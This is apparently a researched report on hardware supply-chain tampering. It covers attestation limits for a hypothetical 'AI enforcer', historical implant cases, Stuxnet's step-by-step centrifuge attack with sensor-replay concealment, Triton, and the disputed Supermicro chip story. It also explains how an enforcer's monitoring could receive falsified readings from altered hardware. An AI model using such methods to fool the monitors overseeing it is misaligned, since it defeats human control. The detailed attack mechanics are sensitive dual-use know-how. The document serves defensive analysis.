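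New chips can be built to hold up better when a signature method is broken. Versal TR supports two post-quantum signature methods, one based on lattices and the other on hashes, and lets its owner use more than one method at startup. If a chip requires two valid signatures based on unrelated mathematics, a forger has to break both methods. If one method has a 20% chance of failing over some period, the other has a 10% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 2%.

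Regularly replacing an AI enforcer's hardware would help, because each new generation could come with fresh keys and newer methods, but someone would have to configure the verifier to accept them. If the founders fixed the list of trusted makers forever, the enforcer would eventually reject every chip on the market. If they allowed changes, whoever controlled the list could add a maker of their own. The verifier also needs expected hashes and up-to-date information about revoked certificates. These currently come from NVIDIA's online services, which may not still be running in sixty years.

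### A valid report from an altered chip

If the cryptography holds, the data center operator is honest and nobody has touched the memory, the attestation report shows that a chip with a key certified by NVIDIA has loaded firmware whose hashes match NVIDIA's list. None of the 64 records can establish that the chip's transistors match the engineers' design.

If a foundry employee made the look-alike cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues designed, the firmware would stay the same. NVIDIA would load a genuine key onto the altered chip as usual, and the chip would pass every check. The trojan in *Evil from Within* would also pass, because it leaves the stored model unchanged. A trojan could also tamper with the circuit that computes the hashes, so that altered firmware produced the expected values.

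Petrie and colleagues accept that their design has this problem. They want outside parties to monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and enclosures, and suggest that inspectors take some components apart to compare them with the design documents. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, adds that different parties could make the enclosure and the guarantee processor, so that one dishonest manufacturer wouldn't control both.

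Attestation could make such inspections more useful if the maker recorded which identifiers belonged to each production batch. An owner could then confirm that a newly installed accelerator came from a batch that inspectors had sampled, which would make it harder for a courier or repair technician to substitute a chip from somewhere else. It would do little against a foundry that altered one chip in the batch, because that chip would have a genuine identifier and would probably not be among those the inspectors opened.

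## Confirmed cases of equipment altered by its maker or in delivery

In 2026, thieves hid small circuit boards inside cryptocurrency wallets but left the security chips alone, so the altered wallets still passed their maker's authenticity check. Governments had already been altering equipment on its way to buyers for decades, and in at least one case two governments owned the factory that made it. Each case below is supported by a recovered device, internal documents or an admission by those responsible. No one has produced such evidence for the disputed reports about Supermicro's server boards.

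### Typewriters in the Moscow embassy

The Soviet Union put implants in at least 16 IBM Selectric typewriters that American diplomats used in Moscow and Leningrad. The earliest altered machines dated from 1976, and the Americans did not find them until 1984. The main account of the discovery, called Project GUNMAN, is a history by the National Security Agency (NSA).

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. The Soviets hollowed out a metal bar inside the machine and filled it with sensors that detected the movement of the arms positioning the ball. The implant recorded each keystroke as four bits, stored eight keystrokes and sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, far fewer than the number of keys, so the listeners had to work out some letters from context. The bursts were close in frequency to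 Soviet television, and the operators could switch the implants off when American inspectors searched for radio signals.

An ally found a bug in its own embassy's equipment and warned the Americans, who then began searching theirs. In 1984, the NSA replaced roughly ten tons of machines at the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old ones home. A technician noticed an extra coil in one typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found an implant. Because the NSA recovered the devices, nobody seriously doubts that they existed. The agency reasonably inferred, but did not directly establish, that Soviet agents installed them while customs held the typewriters.

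### A cipher company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

An electronic cipher machine of this kind generates a stream of random-looking digits *k* and combines it with the message *m*, so that the encrypted text is

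c = m ⊕ k

and anyone who can predict *k* can recover *m* by applying the same operation again. The NSA helped design generators whose output looked random to customers but contained patterns that its own specialists could exploit. Becker and colleagues' altered random number generator works on a similar principle, but they had to tamper with transistors to get there. Crypto AG's owners simply approved a weak design.

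Comparing one machine with another would not have revealed the backdoor, as is true of any backdoor that a maker builds in. The company's own engineers were more of a danger to the scheme. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, designed an algorithm that was too strong. The company had built about 50 machines with it before managers intervened, and it sold those machines to banks.

Some customers were suspicious long before they had proof. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he didn't know who owned his employer. Proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on the CIA's classified history of the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main points later that year. The secret had lasted about fifty years and was exposed by documents rather than by an examination of the machines.

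### Network equipment opened in transit

The evidence for interdiction by the NSA also comes from the agency's own files. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal newsletter from June 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows people carefully opening a Cisco carton. One beacon, installed in equipment that Syria's state telecommunications company had ordered, made contact several months later.

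A separate NSA catalog, which Der Spiegel published in December 2013, lists tools that such a team could install. Some alter only the firmware, but GODSURGE, a tool for Dell servers, uses an added component that connects to the processor's debugging interface, which engineers normally use to find faults. The catalog shows that these tools were available, but not how many targets received them.

Nobody has publicly shown an altered router recovered from a customer, so the only evidence for this case is documents. They are credible because the people doing the work wrote them for colleagues they had no reason to mislead. Cisco took the documents seriously enough to start shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, so that an interceptor would not know which boxes were going to sensitive customers.

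### Pagers with explosives in the battery

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded within minutes of each other. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed at least 37 people and injured about 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

Israel used a network of front companies to make and sell the pagers, which carried the brand of a genuine Taiwanese manufacturer. According to Reuters, each battery pack held about six grams of explosive in a thin sheet between two battery cells, with a strip of flammable material in place of a metal detonator. Hezbollah put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. The batteries ran down a little faster than expected, but Hezbollah was not worried enough to stop using the pagers.

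The pagers went undetected for about seven months after Hezbollah handed them out. The Washington Post reported that Israel had been getting altered radios to Hezbollah since 2015 and had listened through them for nine years.

### How the Ledger implant read a secret without breaking the chip

Criminals have now used similar methods on consumer goods. The French company Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the private keys controlling a person's cryptocurrency. The keys sit in a Secure Element, a chip built to resist attempts to read its contents. During setup, the wallet displays a 24-word recovery phrase for the owner to write down. Anyone who has that phrase can recreate the wallet on another device.

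Each word comes from a list of 2,048, or 2¹¹, which gives

(2¹¹)²⁴ = 2²⁶⁴

possible sequences. One in 256 of them is valid, so a guesser would still face 2²⁵⁶ phrases. But the chip has to send the words to the screen in a form that a person can read, and the implant listens there.

In *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026), hardware hacker Joe Grand took apart an altered Ledger Nano X and found a tiny microcontroller connected to the wires between the Secure Element and the display. Those wires carry patterns of pixels rather than text, so the implant stores the shape of each letter from a to z and looks for matches. The shapes take up about 320 bytes, or roughly 12 bytes per letter. The implant passes the words to a cellular modem, which sends them over 4G. A full recovery phrase has fewer than 200 letters, so one brief connection is enough to send it.

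To make room for the implant, the attackers fitted a smaller battery, replaced its temperature sensor with a fixed resistor and altered the charge gauge so that it always showed full. The antenna was a hand-wound, eight-centimeter wire. The attackers had left the microcontroller's memory unlocked, which let Grand copy the code. The implant's built-in SIM belonged to a data-only Vodafone account in the Netherlands and had stored traces of networks in the Philippines and the United States, although the American one could have come from Grand's own tests.

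Ledger's Genuine Check confirms that a wallet's Secure Element is authentic, and the altered wallets still had authentic ones. Onchain Diary's *The Ledger Supply-Chain Hack* (2026), a case file that separates confirmed facts from estimates, cites Ledger's statement that the check can't detect added hardware if the original chip is still there. Attestation of an AI server can't detect added hardware in that situation either.

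### From the first warnings to the October thefts

Grand describes an earlier scheme in which criminals mailed altered Ledger wallets, with a USB drive soldered inside, to customers whose details had leaked in a 2020 data breach. Another group took genuine wallets from Trezor, Ledger's main competitor, and replaced the microcontroller with one running malicious code. Those wallets gave their owners recovery phrases from a short list the thieves already had.

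A Reddit post in August 2025 warned that someone was selling Ledger Nano X wallets designed to steal. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, reports that Grand found implants in several of them and told Ledger in March 2026. All of Grand's wallets came from short-lived, unauthorized online sellers. Following Ledger's standard advice to buy from its website or an authorized reseller would have protected those buyers.

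It didn't protect customers of CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. On October 8, Mark Karpelès, who once ran the failed Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange, publicly warned that he had found an implant in a Ledger wallet. Thieves emptied hundreds of wallets the next day. Karpelès later said, according to Onchain Diary, that at least two people had told Ledger about altered wallets from December 2025 onward, but that he never saw the company warn the public.

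*Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) describes one man's wallet that arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the Genuine Check. A small board sat under the screen in place of the usual padding, and Karpelès said that opening the device was the only reliable way to find it. The thieves could collect recovery phrases for months without stealing anything, then use them all at once. Zorz cites an analysis by the blockchain research company Bitquery, which found that more than 80% of the drained wallets had first received funds in June or later.

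Bitquery estimated the losses at about $102 million from 335 wallets, an average of roughly $300,000 each. Ledger has not verified the total or the wallet count, and one person can own several wallets. The victims included the operator of an online scam, who lost 60 bitcoins. Martin (2026) reported on October 13, in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases*, that Ledger's researchers had examined affected hardware and confirmed that the implant read the recovery phrase during setup and transmitted it.

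### The same reseller's Trezor wallets

On October 28, a buyer in Indonesia told Trezor that a Safe 5 wallet had an extra board, with a cellular modem and an antenna, between its main board and screen. The buyer had ordered the wallet from CryptoBilis through an online marketplace in August and had moved the money out before finding the board. Trezor published a warning two days later without having examined the device, according to 品傳媒's *Trezor Safe 5傳遭植入竊密模組 官方籲CryptoBilis買家盡速換錢包* (2026). The company thought the implant seemed to work like Ledger's but declined to compare them directly while it was investigating. The buyer had noticed a difference in weight, but Trezor advised customers not to rely on weighing their wallets.

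EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reports that Trezor later identified implants in three Safe 5 wallets that CryptoBilis had sold between August 20 and September 23. Fikar's *Trezor potvrdil čtyři zařízení s implantátem od CryptoBilis*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, gives the number as four. None of the three owners had reported a loss by November 12. Trezor also released a firmware update that neutralizes the implants it knows about, an unusual case of software defeating added hardware. A recovery phrase that has already left the device is still compromised, so the owner needs a new one.

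### Where the wallets were altered

Ledger says someone tampered with the wallets after they left its control. It has suggested that resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned wallets. As of November 30, it had no confirmed case involving a wallet sold through its own website.

A German customer who goes by Johannes disagrees. He told Zetter he bought a Nano X at a MediaMarkt electronics store in August, opened it after the October news and found an implant. He then bought another Nano X from a different MediaMarkt store and found an implant in that too. An employee told him that both devices were new and that the chain sends returns to Ledger. He concluded that Ledger's own supply chain was compromised.

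Buying two wallets and finding implants in both would be very unlikely if altered wallets were rare. If one wallet in a hundred at those stores had an implant, a random buyer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking two in a row. Either the altered wallets were concentrated in the chain's supply, or something is wrong with the account. Ledger said it had not examined his devices and that checks of German retail and distributor stock had found no tampering. However, on November 30 it said altered wallets had turned up outside Southeast Asia and that it was still investigating in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. This makes his story more believable than it was in October but does not confirm it.

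The implants found in Trezor wallets make a compromised Ledger factory a less likely explanation, at least for the Asian wallets, because similar implants appeared in two competing companies' products, both sold through CryptoBilis. The smaller battery and hand-wound antenna in Grand's example also suggest that someone was reworking finished devices. This evidence doesn't identify who did it. A supplier to the reseller, a warehouse worker or a thief returning altered wallets for resale could have had the opportunity. The intact shrink wrap is little evidence that the boxes were unopened, since a small box is easy to rewrap.

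CryptoBilis was also sold that year. A former co-founder said the founders gave up access to the business in March and completed the share transfer in August. No public evidence connects the sale to the tampering. The timing of the sale fits the thefts fairly well, but Grand traces the earliest signs of the implants to mid-2025, before the handover. Investigators had not publicly identified the culprits by early December.

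### Added parts and weakened designs

| Case | What changed | Stage | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters | Added sensors and radio | Delivery, probably at customs | About 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays |
| Crypto AG | Weak encryption design | Design, by the maker | About 50 years | Leaked intelligence histories |
| NSA interdiction | Added parts or altered firmware | Delivery | Months or more; the start date is unknown | Leaked documents |
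| Hezbollah pagers | Explosive in the battery pack | Manufacture, by front companies | About 7 months | The pagers exploded |
| Ledger and Trezor wallets | Added board and modem | After manufacture; exact point disputed | Over a year from the earliest signs to the mass theft | Buyers and researchers opened them |

None of these cases is known to involve a trojan fabricated into a chip. The attackers added parts, rewrote firmware or weakened the design openly within their own company. The replaced microcontroller in the older Trezor scheme comes closest, but it was an ordinary chip with different software. Attackers had little need for a harder method, because they could already read the secret from the typewriter's moving arms or the wallet's screen.

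The list contains only operations that someone discovered or exposed, so it can't rule out that someone has made a chip containing a trojan. A well-made trojan would be harder to discover than a modem under a screen. The owner of a Ledger wallet could find the implant with a screwdriver and a reference photograph, but finding a swapped logic cell would require an electron microscope and would destroy the wallet.

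Most of these operations gathered information, and the pagers were weapons. None is known to have changed a machine's decisions while it appeared to work normally. The NSA's beacons could have allowed that, since an attacker who controls a router can alter the traffic passing through it, but the published documents describe espionage. The Soviet case is the most relevant to long-serving AI hardware because American diplomats received machines through a channel their adversary controlled for years without taking one apart.

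Discovery can also prompt an attacker to act. Axios reported that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to find the explosives, and Grand has suggested that wider publicity hastened the wallet thefts. If a maker finds one altered device and warns the public, the attacker may use all the others at once, but delaying the warning lets more customers start using devices that may have been altered.

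## Stuxnet and other attacks through contractors and maintenance

Stuxnet is a malicious program written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an underground uranium enrichment plant in Iran with no internet connection. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it. Stuxnet changed the programs in the plant's industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors, but did not alter the chips. It probably reached the controllers through people who brought equipment into the plant as part of their jobs.

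Each centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Each cascade at Natanz was a group of 164 connected centrifuges. Engineers programmed the plant's Siemens controllers from Windows laptops, using Siemens's Step 7 software.

### Two versions of Stuxnet

Stuxnet became public in 2010, but an older version existed by November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a virus-scanning website. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It could spread only through Step 7 project files, which engineers exchange when they work on the same controllers. The versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the centrifuges' speed instead, and could copy themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks.

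The old version had to be put directly on an engineer's computer or passed along in an infected file. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) suggests that the attackers changed this because they may have lost access to the people who carried those computers, and so needed a program that could get in without them. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, wrote this several years before the press identified anyone who might have had such access.

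### The engineer, or engineers, at Natanz

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how Stuxnet first got into Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes the earlier one. At the request of the Americans and Israelis, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, set up two companies to gain access to Natanz. The Iranians were suspicious of one, but the other, an installation firm, got in. An Iranian engineer working for the AIVD visited several times as a technician and gathered information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges. The Americans and Israelis used this information to adapt Stuxnet, and around September 2007 the engineer brought it in on a USB stick.

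In 2024, the newspaper identified Erik van Sabben as the main figure in the sabotage. He was a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. Its reporters spoke to dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch security services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source said that Stuxnet was on a water pump that van Sabben installed, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. His objection would matter less if van Sabben had also brought a laptop or a USB stick to set up the pump.

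Reports also differ on when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. DutchNews.nl puts his death two years after the 2007 mission, while SecurityWeek puts it two weeks after the attack. It is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering.

Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and both could be true if several people brought software in. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008), published before Stuxnet was publicly known, quotes a report in another Dutch newspaper, De Telegraaf, that the AIVD had run a secret sabotage operation in Iran's weapons industry and had recently recalled an agent. That makes Dutch involvement more believable, but it doesn't show who brought in which software. If the 2007 date is right, the program was probably the version of Stuxnet that closed valves.

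### The contractors infected in 2009 and 2010

The evidence for the later route is better because every copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected some of these organizations more than once between June 2009 and May 2010.

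Symantec didn't name the organizations, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified most of them from the network names in the lists. Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed all worked in industrial automation. The fifth network was called Kala, and Kaspersky thinks it most likely belonged to Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges.

Langner argues that contractors made good targets because their computers were less well protected than the plant's, and because sooner or later they would carry an infected laptop or USB stick past the guards and connect it to the equipment. They didn't have to know about the attack. But the lists don't record that last step into Natanz, and Symantec presented the contractor route as speculation. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) called Symantec's tracing plausible but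 could not check it without the data.

Researchers also disagree about how the contractors' computers became infected. Symantec thought a USB stick was likely, and concluded that a single stick had infected three computers at the fifth organization. Kaspersky says the first infection came about 12 hours after the programmers finished that version of Stuxnet, which it considers too soon for a stick to have traveled from them to Iran. But the programmers could have sent the file electronically to someone already in Iran, who then copied it to a stick. Symantec also warns that some computers' clocks may have been wrong.

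### How Stuxnet changed the speed

A centrifuge's motor turns at a rate set by a frequency converter, a device that controls the frequency of the current supplied to it. Symantec's analysis of the 2010 version shows how Stuxnet took over the converters:

1. On an engineer's Windows computer, Stuxnet replaces the file that Step 7 uses to communicate with controllers.
2. It looks for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. If it doesn't find them, it leaves the controller's program alone.
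3. It inserts its own code at the start of the controller's program and begins counting reports that the motors are running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz.
4. After about 13 days of normal operation, it waits another two hours and then raises the frequency to 1,410 hertz. This attack lasts 15 minutes.
5. The motors return to normal for about 27 days. Stuxnet then lowers the frequency to 2 hertz and raises it again to 1,064 hertz, in an attack lasting 50 minutes.
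6. It repeats the two attacks in turn, with about 27 days between them.

The delay comes from a counter like the ones in the hardware "time bombs" described earlier. It starts at 1,187,136, increases by up to 60 a minute and triggers the attack at 2,299,104. The minimum wait is therefore

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes,

or 12.9 days. After an attack, the counter restarts from zero, which roughly doubles the wait.

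A frequency of 1,410 hertz corresponds to 84,600 revolutions per minute, and Langner gives the normal speed as 63,000. The stress in a spinning rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed, so it would increase by a factor of (84,600/63,000)², or about 1.8. The slow phase may break a rotor by making it pass through certain speeds at which it vibrates strongly, both as it slows down and as it speeds up.

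### Why the readings looked normal

Symantec and Langner disagree about how Stuxnet hid the changes in speed. Symantec writes that Stuxnet recorded normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software during the attack. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that Stuxnet paused the controller's normal program, which also updated the speeds shown to the operators. The display would have kept showing the last values from before the attack, which would have looked right because the speed normally stays constant.

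The older version, which closed valves, did use a recording. It copied 21 seconds of sensor readings and repeated them throughout the attack. If *x* is the true reading and the attack begins at time *t₀*, the reading reported at a later time *t* is

y(t) = x(t₀ − 21 + ((t − t₀) mod 21)),

where "mod 21" means the remainder after dividing by 21. The controller's own program received these false readings too, so its automatic alarms had nothing to react to. Stuxnet also blocked that program's commands to the valves.

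Engineers who suspected a fault couldn't easily find the altered code, because Stuxnet showed them a clean copy when they used an infected laptop to read the controller's program. If they installed a fresh program from the same laptop, Stuxnet infected that too. According to Symantec, an engineer with an uninfected computer could have recognized the altered code by looking at two blocks of the program.

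Stuxnet could also have falsified the readings of any sensors added to the same controller, but a microphone connected to a separate recorder might have revealed the attack. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

The same weakness exists in any machine that checks its own health. An AI enforcer might read its servers' temperatures, fan speeds and power use through their management controllers. If a technician altered the controllers' firmware, the enforcer could receive normal readings from a server that was overheating or doing extra work. It could compare the reported power use with an electricity meter on a separate network. Software could also look for replayed readings, since real sensor readings vary slightly at random and rarely repeat exactly every 21 seconds. But an attacker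 who expected this check could add random variation to the false readings.

Sensors in a plant can't detect an attack that falsifies an engineer's calculations. SecurityWeek reports that the security company SentinelOne discovered Fast16, malware from 2005 designed to tamper with high-precision calculation programs. Repeating the calculation on an unrelated computer might expose the error.

### How much damage it did

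Nobody outside the operation knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they expected even for an unreliable design. Stuxnet was a possible cause.

The timing fits, because the first known version that changed speeds dates from June 2009. The number also fits, because Langner writes that one infected monitoring computer could have coordinated the attack on up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges (6 × 164). However, he doesn't know whether Natanz used that monitoring software for its motors, or how many controllers Stuxnet infected. He cautions that the breakages could have had a completely different cause.

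Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's program back by two years, while DutchNews.nl puts the delay at several years. Breaking many centrifuges would not necessarily cause a long delay, because in summer 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spares for the 4,000 it was operating. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately avoided breaking everything at once. Frequent, unexplained failures would waste the engineers' time and make them doubt their own competence, whereas a sudden disaster would be easier to trace.

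### Havex and Triton

Attackers can also get in through a supplier's software. In 2013 and 2014, a group that US prosecutors later linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, broke into the websites of several European industrial suppliers. They replaced the genuine installers with versions that also installed Havex, a spying program. At least two of these suppliers made equipment for servicing machines remotely, so an engineer who downloaded maintenance software for a plant could infect the plant with Havex.

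One part of Havex searched the local network for servers that share data between industrial devices and reported what it found. That information could have helped someone plan an attack like Stuxnet, but Havex is not known to have damaged any equipment. Customers installed the program themselves, so the attackers needed no accomplice inside the plants.

Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The attackers reached an engineering computer through the plant's network and used it to put their own code into the controllers. They named one of their files to resemble Schneider's software for reading logs. There is no public evidence that a contractor or Schneider employee helped them, but they used the same computer and programming functions that a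 maintenance engineer would.

A Triconex controller has three processors that compare their results. During the attack the processors disagreed and the controllers shut down the plant, which led investigators to the malicious code. The controllers accept new code only when a physical key switch is in the "program" position, and staff had left it there. If they had turned the key back after their last maintenance job, the attackers would have needed someone at the plant to turn it again.

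Attacks on safety functions have continued. *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (YAC News, 2026) cites November 30 findings by the security research team Unit 42 that a group called CyberAv3ngers had altered controllers' safety logic and weakened alarms.

### What a technician can do that a remote attacker can't

A technician can turn a key, reconnect a cable or carry a file into a building with no outside connection. They can also replace or recalibrate a sensor so that its readings are false before they reach any software. Someone with enough time alone could fit an interposer. Equipment can also arrive already altered, which Langner says had happened to Iran's nuclear program before Stuxnet.

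Repeat visits may be the greatest advantage. The Iranian engineer in the 2019 account first learned how the plant worked, then came back with a program adapted to it. A technician who returns can also check whether the attack succeeded and remove the evidence. Stuxnet's developers had much less control over the later versions. Until Iran blocked the connection in August 2010, they could send updates to infected computers with internet access. However, Langner found no function for switching off the attack code in controllers that were already infected.

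A remote attacker is much harder to arrest and can try many plants at once. Infecting a contractor combines some of the benefits of remote and in-person attacks, because a technician unknowingly carries the program into the plant and so has no reason to act nervous.

### Which controls would have helped

Several common precautions would have made the attack on Natanz harder, but they address different steps:

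| Step in the attack | Possible control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A technician studies the plant | A second person supervises the work | Studying the equipment is part of the job |
| An infected laptop or stick comes in | The plant keeps its own service laptops and never lets them leave | Project files still have to come from outside |
| The laptop changes a controller's program | The controller accepts only programs signed by the plant | Someone may sign a bad program |
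| The laptop hides the change | Another engineer reads the program with a separate, clean laptop | Both laptops may have received the same infected file |
| The display shows normal speeds | Independent sensors measure the machines | The damage may have begun before anyone reacts |

Having two people work together would have been most useful against the engineer with the USB stick, provided the second person understood the job and wasn't also working for the attackers. It would do little against a contractor with an infected laptop, since connecting a laptop to a controller would look routine to both people. Scanning the laptop for viruses would probably have failed too, because no antivirus company understood the copy of Stuxnet submitted in 2007 until years later.

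The attackers behind Stuxnet signed some of its Windows files with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. A plant would therefore be safer if it kept its own signing key on a separate machine and had someone compare each new program with the approved version before signing it. Signed installers could also have protected Havex's victims if the suppliers had kept their signing keys off their websites and the customers had checked the signatures.

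Official advice now covers many of these points. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies in May 2025, tells plants to reconsider remote access for contractors. Plants that still need it should require strong authentication, limit each person's access to the equipment the job involves, and disable unused accounts. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends using approved USB drives and scanning them for malware. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in January 2026, advises plants to monitor every connection and plan how to cut connections off.

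Cutting the connections would stop a remote attacker, but at Natanz the altered controllers could keep running the attack without outside contact. Independent sensors are the best of these measures for detecting an attack that has already reached the controllers. The sensors need maintenance too, so a plant should have them serviced by a different contractor from the one that services the controllers.

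## The Supermicro reports and other disputed implants

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added a tiny chip to Supermicro servers. The chip is the most famous alleged hardware implant, and Supermicro, of San Jose, California, denies that it ever existed. Eight years later, no board carrying the chip appears to have become public, and nobody has published an analysis of it like those that several security companies have published of Stuxnet.

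### "The Big Hack"

According to Bloomberg, Amazon was considering buying a company called Elemental in 2015 and hired outside testers to check its security. Elemental shipped several servers to the testers in Ontario, who reportedly found a chip on the Supermicro motherboards that wasn't in the original design and was not much bigger than a grain of rice. Bloomberg said US investigators had traced such chips to four subcontractors' factories in China, where middlemen had offered bribes for changes to the boards. It also reported that almost 30 companies were affected, and that Apple had found malicious chips and told the FBI.

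The article relied on 17 unnamed people, including six current or former national security officials, three people at Apple and two in Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg wrote that they had confirmed the tampering "and other elements of the attacks", so some of them may not have known about the chip. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security and had explained implants to the reporters, sorted the article's claims by source in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019). He concluded that nearly all the important details about Amazon came from one or two people. One person had read a report prepared for Amazon, and another had seen photographs and X-rays.

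FitzPatrick suspects a chain of misunderstandings. In his version, Apple found malware in some firmware. Amazon found odd parts that turned out to be counterfeit or badly reworked, and it also had a report on what implants could do. People without a hardware background then passed these stories along until they merged. This is guesswork too, but it would explain how both the sources and the companies could be sincere.

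Bloomberg reported a different implant five days later. Yossi Appleboum, co-head of the security company Sepio Systems, said he had found it in the network connector of a telecom company's Supermicro server, according to Axios' *Bloomberg* (2018). He could not name the telecom company because of a confidentiality agreement. ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro* reports that he objected to the focus on one manufacturer and said the problem affected the whole industry.

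### Where the chip supposedly sat

Bloomberg gave few technical details, but its pictures offered some clues. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, describes a six-pin part, about 1 by 2 millimeters, in a type of ceramic package often used for capacitors. An animation showed it in an unused space between the server's management controller and the flash memory chip that probably holds the controller's firmware.

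That would be a good place for an implant. The memory chip sends its data over four signal wires, so six pins are enough to connect to those wires and draw power. Markettos suggests how an attack might proceed:

1. The server receives power, and the management controller starts reading its firmware from the flash memory.
2. The implant changes a few bits as they pass along the wires.
3. The altered instructions make the controller fetch its operating system from a network address the attacker chose.
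4. The controller, now running the attacker's software, reads or changes the server's main memory.

The third step works only if the controller's startup program lets it load an operating system over the network, which Markettos calls a substantial "if". The implant could leave the memory chip's contents unchanged, so someone who removed the chip and read it would find the genuine firmware. The trojan in *Evil from Within* hides similarly, by altering a model's weights on their way to the accelerator.

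Readers of Markettos's article objected that an attacker at the factory could have installed malicious firmware instead of designing a custom chip. One reply was that owners often update firmware, and an implant would survive the update. Another reader, who designs hardware, thought the pictured part looked like a standard radio component chosen as an illustration. If so, the picture is weak evidence about any real implant. Markettos found the attack plausible but warned that there were "few facts, and much supposition".

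### The denials and the audit

Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. It thought Bloomberg might have confused the story with an infected driver that Apple found on one Supermicro server in 2016. Four days later, Apple told Congress in a letter that its security tools constantly scanned for the kind of outgoing traffic the implants supposedly produced and had found none.

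In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, writes that the company commissioned only one outside report on Elemental, that the report identified no modified hardware, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. This conflicts with Bloomberg's account on a point that the report itself could settle. Amazon would have been more convincing if it had let independent specialists read the report instead of only describing it.

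The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018) looked for loopholes in the denials and found some in Amazon's but hardly any in Apple's. Public companies can get into serious trouble for lying to investors, and both companies could have declined to discuss national security. Supermicro's denial carries less weight on its own, because factories could have altered its boards without its knowledge.

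Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on October 5 that it had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's assessments, and the US Department of Homeland Security agreed the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *US government sides with Amazon and Apple over Bloomberg spy chip report*. Neither agency said it had inspected any servers. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, later said he had asked for evidence supporting the story but had seen none, according to Business Insider (2018).

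Supermicro then hired outside investigators. Supermicro (2018) told customers on December 11 that the investigators had tested a representative sample of motherboards, including the type Bloomberg had pictured and boards bought by companies named in the article, and had found no malicious hardware. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the investigators as Nardello & Co and reported that they had also checked software and design files.

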